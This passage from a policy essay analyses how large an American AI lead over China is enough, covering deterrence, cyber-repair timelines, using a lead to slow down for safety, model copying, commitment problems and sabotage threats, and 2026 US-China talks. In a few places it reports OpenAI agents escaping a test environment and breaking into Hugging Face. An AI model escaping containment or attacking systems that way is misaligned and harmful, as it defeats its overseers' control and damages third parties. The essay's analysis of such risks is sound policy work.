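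For this to succeed, the leader's costs would have to fall well before the defender's and stay lower while the leader built an enormous amount of equipment. The defender would have to miss the preparations or be unable to respond, and the leader would have to trust a plan it had never tested. If the equipment took three years to build and the lead was six months, the defender would have the same cheap production for most of the construction period. The danger therefore seems to come from a gap of years, at a time when AI already runs much of industry, or from progress so fast that a few months bring advances that would normally take years. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion. Winter-Levy adds that temporary openings are possible, since the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s.

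That history is partly reassuring for the United States, because Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, while American ones sail straight into it from two coasts. If AI makes submarines easier to find, the American fleet will probably be among the last to lose its ability to hide. As far as nuclear weapons alone are concerned, the United States could probably be several months behind China in AI and still be safe.

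But the United States wants more from its armed forces than safety from invasion. Nuclear threats are most convincing when they protect something a country would run a real risk of nuclear war to keep. Fearon concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military computers could make conventional operations much more powerful, at least for a while. Lonergan and Jensen arrive at a low minimum partly because they consider only the security of the homeland. Someone who thinks the United States must be able to defend Taiwan would set a higher minimum, even if they agreed with everything Lonergan and Jensen say about nuclear deterrence.

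### Six months of repairs and a four-month lead

Fearon worries less about a Chinese first strike than about AI helping terrorists and other small groups, for instance to make biological weapons. Threats of nuclear retaliation are useless against them, so a government has to rely on resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability "to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover".

Computer security shows how resilience and a lead can substitute for each other. Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals, banks and power stations. Defenders in the leading country get the model first and use it on their own systems, but they need six months to find the flaws, write fixes and install them everywhere. The country's lead is four months, so its rival gets an equally good model two months before the defenders finish and can attack whatever they have not yet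 fixed.

If defenders need F months to make repairs and their country's lead is again L months, the country is exposed for F − L months, or not at all if L is greater than F. A country that is behind has a negative L, so it is exposed for more than F months.

| Lead | Exposure if repairs take 6 months | Exposure if repairs take 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind | 9 months | 6 months |
| Level | 6 months | 3 months |
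| 4 months ahead | 2 months | None |
| 8 months ahead | None | None |

A country four months ahead can remove its exposure by extending the lead to six months or by cutting repair time to four. It should do whichever costs less. A lead longer than six months has no added value for this purpose.

Faster repairs also protect against criminals, who will probably get similar models sooner or later, and they still work if the lead disappears. If a spy copies the model on the day it is finished, the lead is zero for these attacks and the exposure is six months, even if American researchers are years ahead. The same happens if the developer releases the model to everybody on the first day, so the lead is only useful if defenders get access before the public does.

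The example understates the country's exposure because developers keep releasing new models. If a new model arrives every six months and each reveals new flaws, the country is exposed for two months out of every six. With the same lead and the same speed of repair, a release every three months would leave it exposed for two months out of every three. AI can help by writing the fixes, but a hospital still has to schedule time to switch off its machines and install them.

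Mearsheimer's argument for a surplus to cover uncertainty also applies here, because a few neglected computers may take years to repair and attackers need only one way in. Some weaknesses, such as vulnerability to a new disease, may also be much harder to fix than software. But a government can reduce some of the uncertainty by inspecting the country's own hospitals and power stations. It has far less control over how long its lead will be.

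Resilience could also determine which country gains the most economically from AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says countries should aim for the greatest benefit from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He assumes that accidents will keep happening, as they do in other complicated technologies, so a country that copes well with them could overtake one that built the best models first. Jackson supports this with scenarios, which show that it is possible but not that it is likely.

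### Noticing in time

All of this helps little if a government can't tell how close it is to the floor. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, drew on interviews with senior national security leaders and found "deep technical uncertainty". People could imagine completely incompatible futures for international security from the same technology. Leaders who disagree that much about what AI will do are unlikely to agree on how far behind it is safe to be.

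This is a particular difficulty for Mazarr. He objects to threatening sabotage partly because no government would know enough about a rival's progress to say when the dangerous moment had come, but his own strategy requires the United States to know whether it is falling decisively behind. He can fairly reply that the two decisions need different standards of evidence, since spending an extra $20 billion on research because of a false alarm would waste money, while bombing a data centre because of one could start a war. Frelinger and Mueller depend less on good intelligence because they want the country to prepare for trouble whatever course the technology takes.

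Governments can also raise the alarm too early. Mueller, in his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A president surrounded by such advisers might treat every Chinese advance as a sign that the floor was near, and a policy officially aimed at sufficiency would then be hard to distinguish from seeking the largest possible lead.

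A country at the frontier can partly solve this problem by testing its best model against its own defences. If American experts use the model to attack American power companies, or to search for American submarines, they learn roughly what a rival a few months behind will soon be able to do, without having to spy on it. A country that is behind can't run the same test, because the models it has to worry about are better than any it has. So even if being several months behind were safe in itself, a government in that position would find it harder to know that it was still safe.

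A government would also need time to react if its rival started to pull away. Suppose it can fall at most six months behind and still be secure, and the rival gains half a month every month. If the government needs four months to be sure of this and another eight for new spending to take effect, it loses six months before anything improves. To stay secure, it has to be at least level with its rival when the rival starts to pull away.

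## Enough time to make AI safe

A country that is further ahead than its security requires can use the difference to slow down. It can test a model for longer before building the next one, or stop training for a while, without letting its rival overtake it. If L is again the lead in months and F is now the floor, the country has L − F months for this.

Suppose the rival keeps going at full speed while the leader moves at a fraction s of full speed. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. The leader reaches the floor after

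(L − F)/(1 − s) months.

A leader that is seven months ahead and needs to stay at least three months ahead could go at half speed for eight months or stop completely for four. Either choice delays it by four months, because eight months at half speed produce only four months of progress. Going at half speed spreads the delay over a longer period while development continues, which helps if safety researchers need newer models to study but does harm if the current model is already dangerous.

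A country can increase its lead, L, by slowing the rival down or by speeding itself up, but only slowing the rival gives it more time before it must reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the rival will reach that level in 20 months and the leader could reach it in 13. If the leader must stay at least three months ahead, it can wait until month 17. If it speeds up so that it could get there in month 10, its lead grows to ten months, but it still can't wait beyond month 17. If it delays the rival by three months instead, it can wait until month 20. Speeding up gives researchers advanced models to study sooner, which may be very useful, but it also gives the rival better models to copy.

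### Rules that cost days

Some safety measures barely affect the lead. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the best-known proposals in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Alexander allowed $25 million for the testing, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the cost to about 1 per cent of training. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which he expected to be the next demands. A developer that could have trained a model ten times as big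 as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as big.

Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, safety rules that reduce the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if he underestimates this effect by a factor of ten, the rules would shorten it by only one to two months. He also cites a calculation in which large chip sales to China cut the American advantage from 30 times to 1.7, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 months. He reasonably complains that some people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race support these sales.

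In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules, so it only suggests that the same is true of AI. Abiri also argues that leads in AI disappear within months and aren't worth sacrificing safety for. But if that is true, a country can't count on keeping a lead long enough to use it for safety.

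Alexander's estimate covers only disclosure and testing. If a test finds something dangerous, the developer has to stop and fix it, which could take far longer than six days.

A developer that slows down might still lose less time than the formula implies, because setbacks keep even a developer going as fast as it can below full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a hurried developer loses two months in every twelve to such setbacks, its average speed is about 83 per cent of full speed, and a careful developer working steadily at 80 per cent would hardly fall behind it.

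### Theft and copying

The formula assumes that the rival has to build its own models. Suppose the leader pauses with a seven-month lead, and after two months the rival's spy copies its best model. The lead drops from five months to zero, which is three months below the floor, and the leader has to abandon the pause. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason, and thinks the leading developers are not on course to protect themselves against another government's spies.

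Security is therefore a sensible first use of the time. If a theft would wipe out all seven months, and a month of security work would halve the chance of one, the work saves more time than it takes, on average, if the chance was above one in four to begin with. The work is worth doing even at a lower risk if falling below the floor is much worse than losing a few spare months.

A leader that moves faster than its rival could rebuild some of its lost lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally good models, because it has more chips. At that rate, it would take a little over three months to regain a three-month lead.

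The American lead has mostly stayed at around seven months, though it should keep growing if American developers really have such an advantage in speed. Copying is the most likely explanation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow so closely. One way to follow is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply and use methods that others have already paid to discover. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation removes about half of it, though the evidence for the second figure is weak.

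A follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does, because there is less left to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival seven months behind is moving at the leader's full speed, that 65 per cent of its progress is its own work and 35 per cent is copying, and that the copied part shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader slows to half speed, its lead takes about ten months to fall to three months, instead of the eight it would take if the rival kept its full speed. If the leader slows to 80 per cent, its lead never falls below three months, because a rival that close also moves at 80 per cent. If the leader prevented the copying, it could slow to 65 per cent and keep all seven months.

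The rival may not behave as this example assumes, because it can keep learning for some time from models that are already public and can do more research of its own. ChinaTalk reaches a more cautious conclusion, that limits on compute or on automated research would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

American developers could also keep building at full speed and release each model later. ChinaTalk suggests that if copying saves China six months, holding models back for an extra six months might leave the gap about the same, since Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from. But later releases wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a later public release would not have stopped them.

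### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the better one, the United States has tightened its export controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. China doesn't match what American developers achieve in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the worse future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that in such a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would put off regulation for fear of losing.

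This is a good safety argument for a wide lead, and the paper gives both a size for the lead, 12 to 24 months, and a reason for wanting it. But Anthropic doesn't treat a lead beyond 24 months as optional. In the better future it describes, the lead "is growing", and the contest has no finish line: more compute produces better algorithms and then a lasting lead in AI itself. Anthropic names no point at which democracies should stop widening the lead or start to use it. The range is also what Anthropic thinks better controls could achieve by 2028, not an estimate of how long safety work will take. So it is better understood as a milestone on the way to the largest possible lead than as a sufficient lead.

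That September, Anthropic's chief executive suggested more specifically that developers use a lead for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was concerned that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of badly behaved agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but researchers can learn far more from current models. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

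A delay of one to two years that keeps the lead over China at three months or more requires an initial lead of 15 to 27 months, slightly more than Anthropic had hoped for in May. The present lead of about seven months allows a delay of about four. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China and should therefore keep it "as large as possible". When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

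Amodei's position is consistent if every extra month of safety work is worth having. But his own figures suggest a stopping point, because a lead of more than 27 months would allow a longer delay than the one he describes. His use of the word "even" means he might want more than two years, but he would then have to say what the extra time was for.

### Four months or ten years

The size of a sufficient lead depends on how long safety work takes, and estimates range from months to many years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possible responses by how much time would be available:

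| Plan | Time for safety work | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1 to 3 years | A lead secured by the US government |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's own lead |
| D | Very little | A small team in a company that mostly doesn't slow down |

The four months in the example fall within Plan C, in which the company does what safety work it can and then quickly hands much of the remaining work to AI systems. Amodei's year or two falls within Plan B.

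In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks neither is nearly enough. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI to help them. In his view, making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing.

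If four months of safety work are enough, the United States already has the lead it needs. If the work takes a year or two, a wider lead could determine whether it gets finished, and the safety argument for Anthropic's policy is strongest in this case. If the work takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and another six months would help much less than an agreement with China. Supporters of the largest possible lead can answer that six months might still prevent some disasters, particularly if AI is doing much of the safety research by then. Neither side can settle this, because nobody has measured how much each extra month of lead reduces the risk.

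### Who would slow down

No single company controls how a national lead is used. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has said that the top American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months and seldom lead China by more than six months to a year. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can pause for two months before it loses first place. If it pauses for longer, the competitor takes the lead, and the country keeps advancing almost as fast as before.

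Anthropic's own rules changed under this pressure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old pledge was not quite as firm as it sounded. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

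The condition is consistent with the formula, since a company with no lead has no time to spend on safety. But it gives every company a reason to get ahead before being careful, and it leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant.

AI companies have slowed their work by a few weeks at a time. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race, though it is about an eighth of the shorter period he had asked for in September. He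 also says Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at its own expense.

The federal government has shown little interest in using the country's lead in AI to gain time for safety. Rodriguez reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Trump has opposed calls to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. An official who thinks this way will consider any lead too small to use for safety, and would want to protect a larger one too.

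Amodei wants to address the rivalry between companies with a law that applies to all of them. On 30 November he proposed a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before developers could use a powerful new model to help build its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. If a new generation normally takes six months and the rule adds two or three, American developers would move at 75 or 67 per cent of full speed and use up the four spare months of their lead in 16 or 12 months, respectively. It might take longer, because researchers could continue working with older models during the wait. Congress would then have to lift the rule unless the United States had found a way to slow China down or persuaded it to adopt a similar rule.

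## Enough to bargain, but not so much that it provokes

If China adopted the same waiting period as the United States, neither country would gain on the other during it. People disagree about whether a larger American lead would make China more likely to accept a waiting period. Anthropic has argued that engagement with China works best from a large capabilities advantage. Research on the causes of war suggests that a large lead could make China less likely to accept, because a country that expects to fall far behind may act before that happens, and may not believe the leading country's promises about what it will do afterwards.

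### When a rival would rather race

A country that thinks it can win a race has little reason to accept limits on the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. If the gap were two years and growing, Beijing might give up on overtaking the United States and settle for an agreement that kept it from falling further behind.

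A large lead could also make the leader more willing to talk, because it would still be well ahead if the rival cheated. If the rival secretly kept working through an agreed three-month pause, a leader that began 24 months ahead would still be 21 months ahead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Donald Trump's belief that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. But Trump also said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This suggests that a leader who wants to keep his entire lead may agree to talks but refuse to make concessions.

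By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a close race is probably the only kind that can avoid a serious risk of war. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, a country can race without that risk only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. The assumptions rule out the first condition, and a project that needs enormous data centres is probably impossible to hide, so only the third remains. If the United States pulled far ahead, it would remove China's last reason not to attack.

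McGuire's claim about negotiation and Katzke and Futerman's claim about war could both be true. A rival that is close behind may prefer racing to negotiating or attacking. As the gap grows, racing looks less promising, and the rival has to choose between making a deal, attacking and accepting defeat. A deal is attractive only if the rival expects the leader to keep it.

### A promise the leader would break

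In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight, since fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Nobody can force a state to keep its promises, so a state that is growing stronger can't convince others that it won't demand more later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that bargaining can fail for this reason when power shifts far and fast enough.

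A small example with invented figures shows how. A leader and a rival divide something worth 1 in each of three periods. If they come into conflict, each side pays a cost of 0.1, and the winner takes everything from that period on. The conflict could be a war or a campaign of sabotage. The rival has an even chance of winning now, so if it acts at once it can expect

3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4.

If they make a deal instead, the leader can give the rival at most the whole of the first period's stake, which is 1. After that, the leader is stronger and the rival's chance of winning has dropped to q. The leader makes the offers, so it will give the rival only as much as the rival could get by fighting over the last two periods, 2q − 0.1. The most the deal can be worth to the rival is therefore

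1 + 2q − 0.1 = 0.9 + 2q.

| Rival's later chance of winning (q) | Most a deal can give it | What it expects from acting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | Deal |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Deal |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Break-even |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Conflict |

Even in the last row, conflict wastes 0.2 of the 3 available. Each side can expect 1.4 from it, so both would prefer an even split of 1.5 each. But at least 0.5 of the rival's share would have to come after the first period, when the rival could get only 0.1 by fighting, so the leader would have no reason to hand over more than that. The rival can foresee this, so it acts in the first period.

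The break-even chance of 0.25 implies a ceiling on the lead. If the two countries start level and each month of lead lowers the rival's chance by 2.5 percentage points, the ceiling is ten months. The leader can get a deal if the rival expects it to be eight months ahead by the next period, but not if the rival expects it to be 16 months ahead.

This ceiling depends heavily on how fast the lead grows. Suppose the rival's chance still ends at 0.1 but falls in two steps, to 0.3 in the second period and 0.1 in the third. In the second period the rival could get 0.5 by fighting, so the leader has to offer it that much. A deal is then worth up to 1.5 at the start, and the rival accepts. A lead of 16 months that builds up slowly may therefore be safer than one of 12 months that appears before the two sides can renegotiate. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, the lead may grow too fast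 for them to renegotiate.

The example also gives some support to the case for the largest possible lead. A rival with only a 0.3 chance of winning expects 0.8 from acting now, which is less than the first period's stake alone, so it will accept a deal however much stronger the leader is about to become. The danger therefore lies only in the process of gaining a large lead, and the United States, with perhaps seven times as much computing power as China, might already be past it. But China's chance of stopping an American AI project depends on its hackers, spies and missiles as well as its chips, and these may still be good enough to make acting now worthwhile.

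The ceiling also disappears if the damage to the rival from conflict is 0.5 or more, because acting now is then worth no more than the first period's stake. The damage from a war between nuclear powers would far outweigh almost anything they could win. So the ceiling probably matters between the United States and China only if the weaker side has a less damaging way to stop the stronger one.

All these chances are the rival's own estimates, which may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is stronger. It adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon's view that AI can't reliably disarm a nuclear power would therefore reduce the danger only if Beijing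 shared it. Public boasting can add to these worries. Katzke and Futerman say Dario Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" would give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Trump's claim to be ten years ahead could have the same effect if Beijing believed it.

### Sabotage as a ceiling

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an easier way to stop a leader in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its data centres or power supply with computer viruses, and finally bomb them. Each government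 knows this would happen, so none of them tries.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They suggest ways to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would bring which response. A country can still be ahead under this arrangement, but its rival enforces a limit on the lead.

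Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the idea that year in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. One objection was that rivals might not believe the threat. Few people would doubt a threat of nuclear retaliation, but enforcing mutual assured AI malfunction might require a country to attack a nuclear-armed rival first, over software that has not yet harmed anyone. They also thought the thresholds for an attack were unclear, since from outside a bid for world domination might look the same as work on a new commercial chatbot. Mazarr's own alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, does not rely on such a threat.

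In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it did in the Cold War, and argue that governments could treat fully automated AI research as the main warning sign. This is a reasonable answer on thresholds, but American developers already use AI for part of their research, so governments would still have to decide how much automation is too much.

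The threat of sabotage does less to solve the problem of credibility. Suppose a successful bid for control is worth 10 to the leader and a sabotaged one leaves it 5 worse off. The leader will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above two in three. If the loss were 100, as it might be with nuclear retaliation, a chance of about one in 11 would be enough to deter it. Vague threats work well when the punishment is much larger than the prize, but losing a data centre may not be that bad. Sabotage may also have to succeed repeatedly. If each attack delays the leader by three months, a rival that is 12 months behind needs four successful attacks to draw level, and the leader will improve its defences after each one.

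### How likely is an attack?

Katzke and Futerman think a preventive attack is a serious possibility. An attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and might prefer even a risky attack to permanent insecurity. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out such an attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of mathematical games. In the simplest game, they would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse.

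These conclusions follow from assumptions that Chinese leaders may not share. According to Rendall and colleagues, China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, has no reason to start a war over who gets the best model first. Katzke and Futerman accept this. They say other countries could probably keep up if military power grew gradually, and they distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, which need not be as provocative.

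There are few close historical parallels. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it. China would have even more to fear from bombing data centres in the United States, so an open attack seems unlikely unless Beijing is convinced it is about to lose everything. Secret sabotage is much more plausible, because the attacker can deny it and stop if it goes badly. War could still start if the victim mistook an accident for sabotage or blamed the wrong country for a real attack.

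Fear of superintelligence could also help the two countries to agree. Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If racing alone were worth 5, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma instead. Racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust would not help.

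The difference between 3 and 5 comes mostly from the risks of winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner could lose control of its own superintelligence, and that even a controlled one could destroy American democracy by giving too much power to whoever ran it. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. These risks will not sway a government that is confident it can control what it builds. If so, a larger lead might help negotiations less than evidence that convinces both governments the technology is dangerous.

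### The talks of 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI again in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed it during trade consultations before a summit in Washington. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the wording of the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

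An incident channel would be useful if, say, an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other and neither government knew whether somebody had ordered it. But it would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which ones to pass on. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 expected the November round to take up these questions, beginning with what counts as a major risk.

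On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November.

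Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

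China entered talks when American models were only months ahead, so a lead of 12 to 24 months isn't needed to start them. Someone who agrees with Anthropic could reply that the talks achieved little because the lead was small. McGuire thought the September summit had already achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

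The talks went ahead despite the prospect of a growing American lead. Xi met Trump days after the new chip controls. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead". On a simple reading of Fearon and Powell, the prospect of a growing lead should have made China less willing to agree to anything.

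But neither government gave up anything it would want back once it was stronger. An incident channel is equally useful whichever side is ahead, and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions doesn't limit either side's models or chips. Bessent similarly said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The commitment problem arises when one side has to trust the other not to use its growing strength, and the talks had not yet reached that stage.

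The two governments also had other reasons to get along. They were negotiating over tariffs and farm purchases, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both had recently seen from OpenAI's agents what an AI accident might look like. Joe Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is hard to credit the similar understanding in Shenzhen to the size of the American lead in 2026. A limit on training runs would be a much better test, because each government would have to believe that the other would still observe it after pulling ahead.

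## Whether a different goal would change the sense of loss

Leaders whose country is seven months ahead in AI can still feel that they are losing if it was recently 12 months ahead or they expected it to be. People who feel that way tend to take bigger risks, which in AI might include rushing an untested system into use or sabotaging a rival. If an official goal affects what leaders regard as a loss, replacing "the largest possible lead" with "at least six months" might make them more cautious, even if the lead stayed the same. Some psychological evidence supports this idea, but most of the evidence concerns money, exercise or sport, and some of it suggests that a badly chosen figure would make leaders more reckless.

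### Gains, losses and risk

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, assumes that people judge an option by the situation it would leave them in. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that this was a poor description of how people actually choose. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Someone who ends the year with $30,000 will be pleased if they expected $20,000 and disappointed if they expected $40,000.

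Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked people how large the possible win in a 50-50 bet had to be for them to risk a given loss. The median answer was $101 for a possible loss of $50 and $202 for a possible loss of $100.

People also become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. The difference between losing nothing and losing $100 feels larger than the difference between losing $900 and losing $1,000. This makes people cautious when choosing between gains. It makes them more willing to gamble when choosing between losses, because a further loss hurts less than the first one did and a gamble offers a chance of getting back to zero.

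Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these effects from 25 graduate students, who chose between imaginary gambles and sums they could have for certain. The median results give the following values for a gain or loss of size x:

- a gain is worth x^0.88
- a loss is worth −2.25 × x^0.88

All 25 students mostly avoided risk when they were likely to win something and mostly took risks when they were likely to lose something. Their individual answers were less consistent. When the students faced the same gamble again on another day, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. The formula therefore predicts people's general tendencies better than it predicts a single decision by one president.

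### A seven-month lead, judged two ways

Suppose a country's lead has shrunk from 12 months to seven, and its government is considering a risky measure, such as handing most AI research to AI agents that nobody has tested properly. The measure is equally likely to restore the lead to 12 months or cut it to two, so the average result is seven months, the same as doing nothing.

A leader who judges everything against the old 12 months sees doing nothing as a loss of five months, which is worth

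−2.25 × 5^0.88 = −9.3.

The gamble offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing ten months, so it is worth

0.5 × (−2.25 × 10^0.88) = −8.5.

The gamble is less bad, and the leader takes it.

Now suppose the leader judges the same choice against a floor of six months. Doing nothing leaves the country one month above the floor, which is worth +1. The gamble could leave it six months above or four months below, so it is worth

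0.5 × 6^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 4^0.88 = 2.4 − 3.8 = −1.4.

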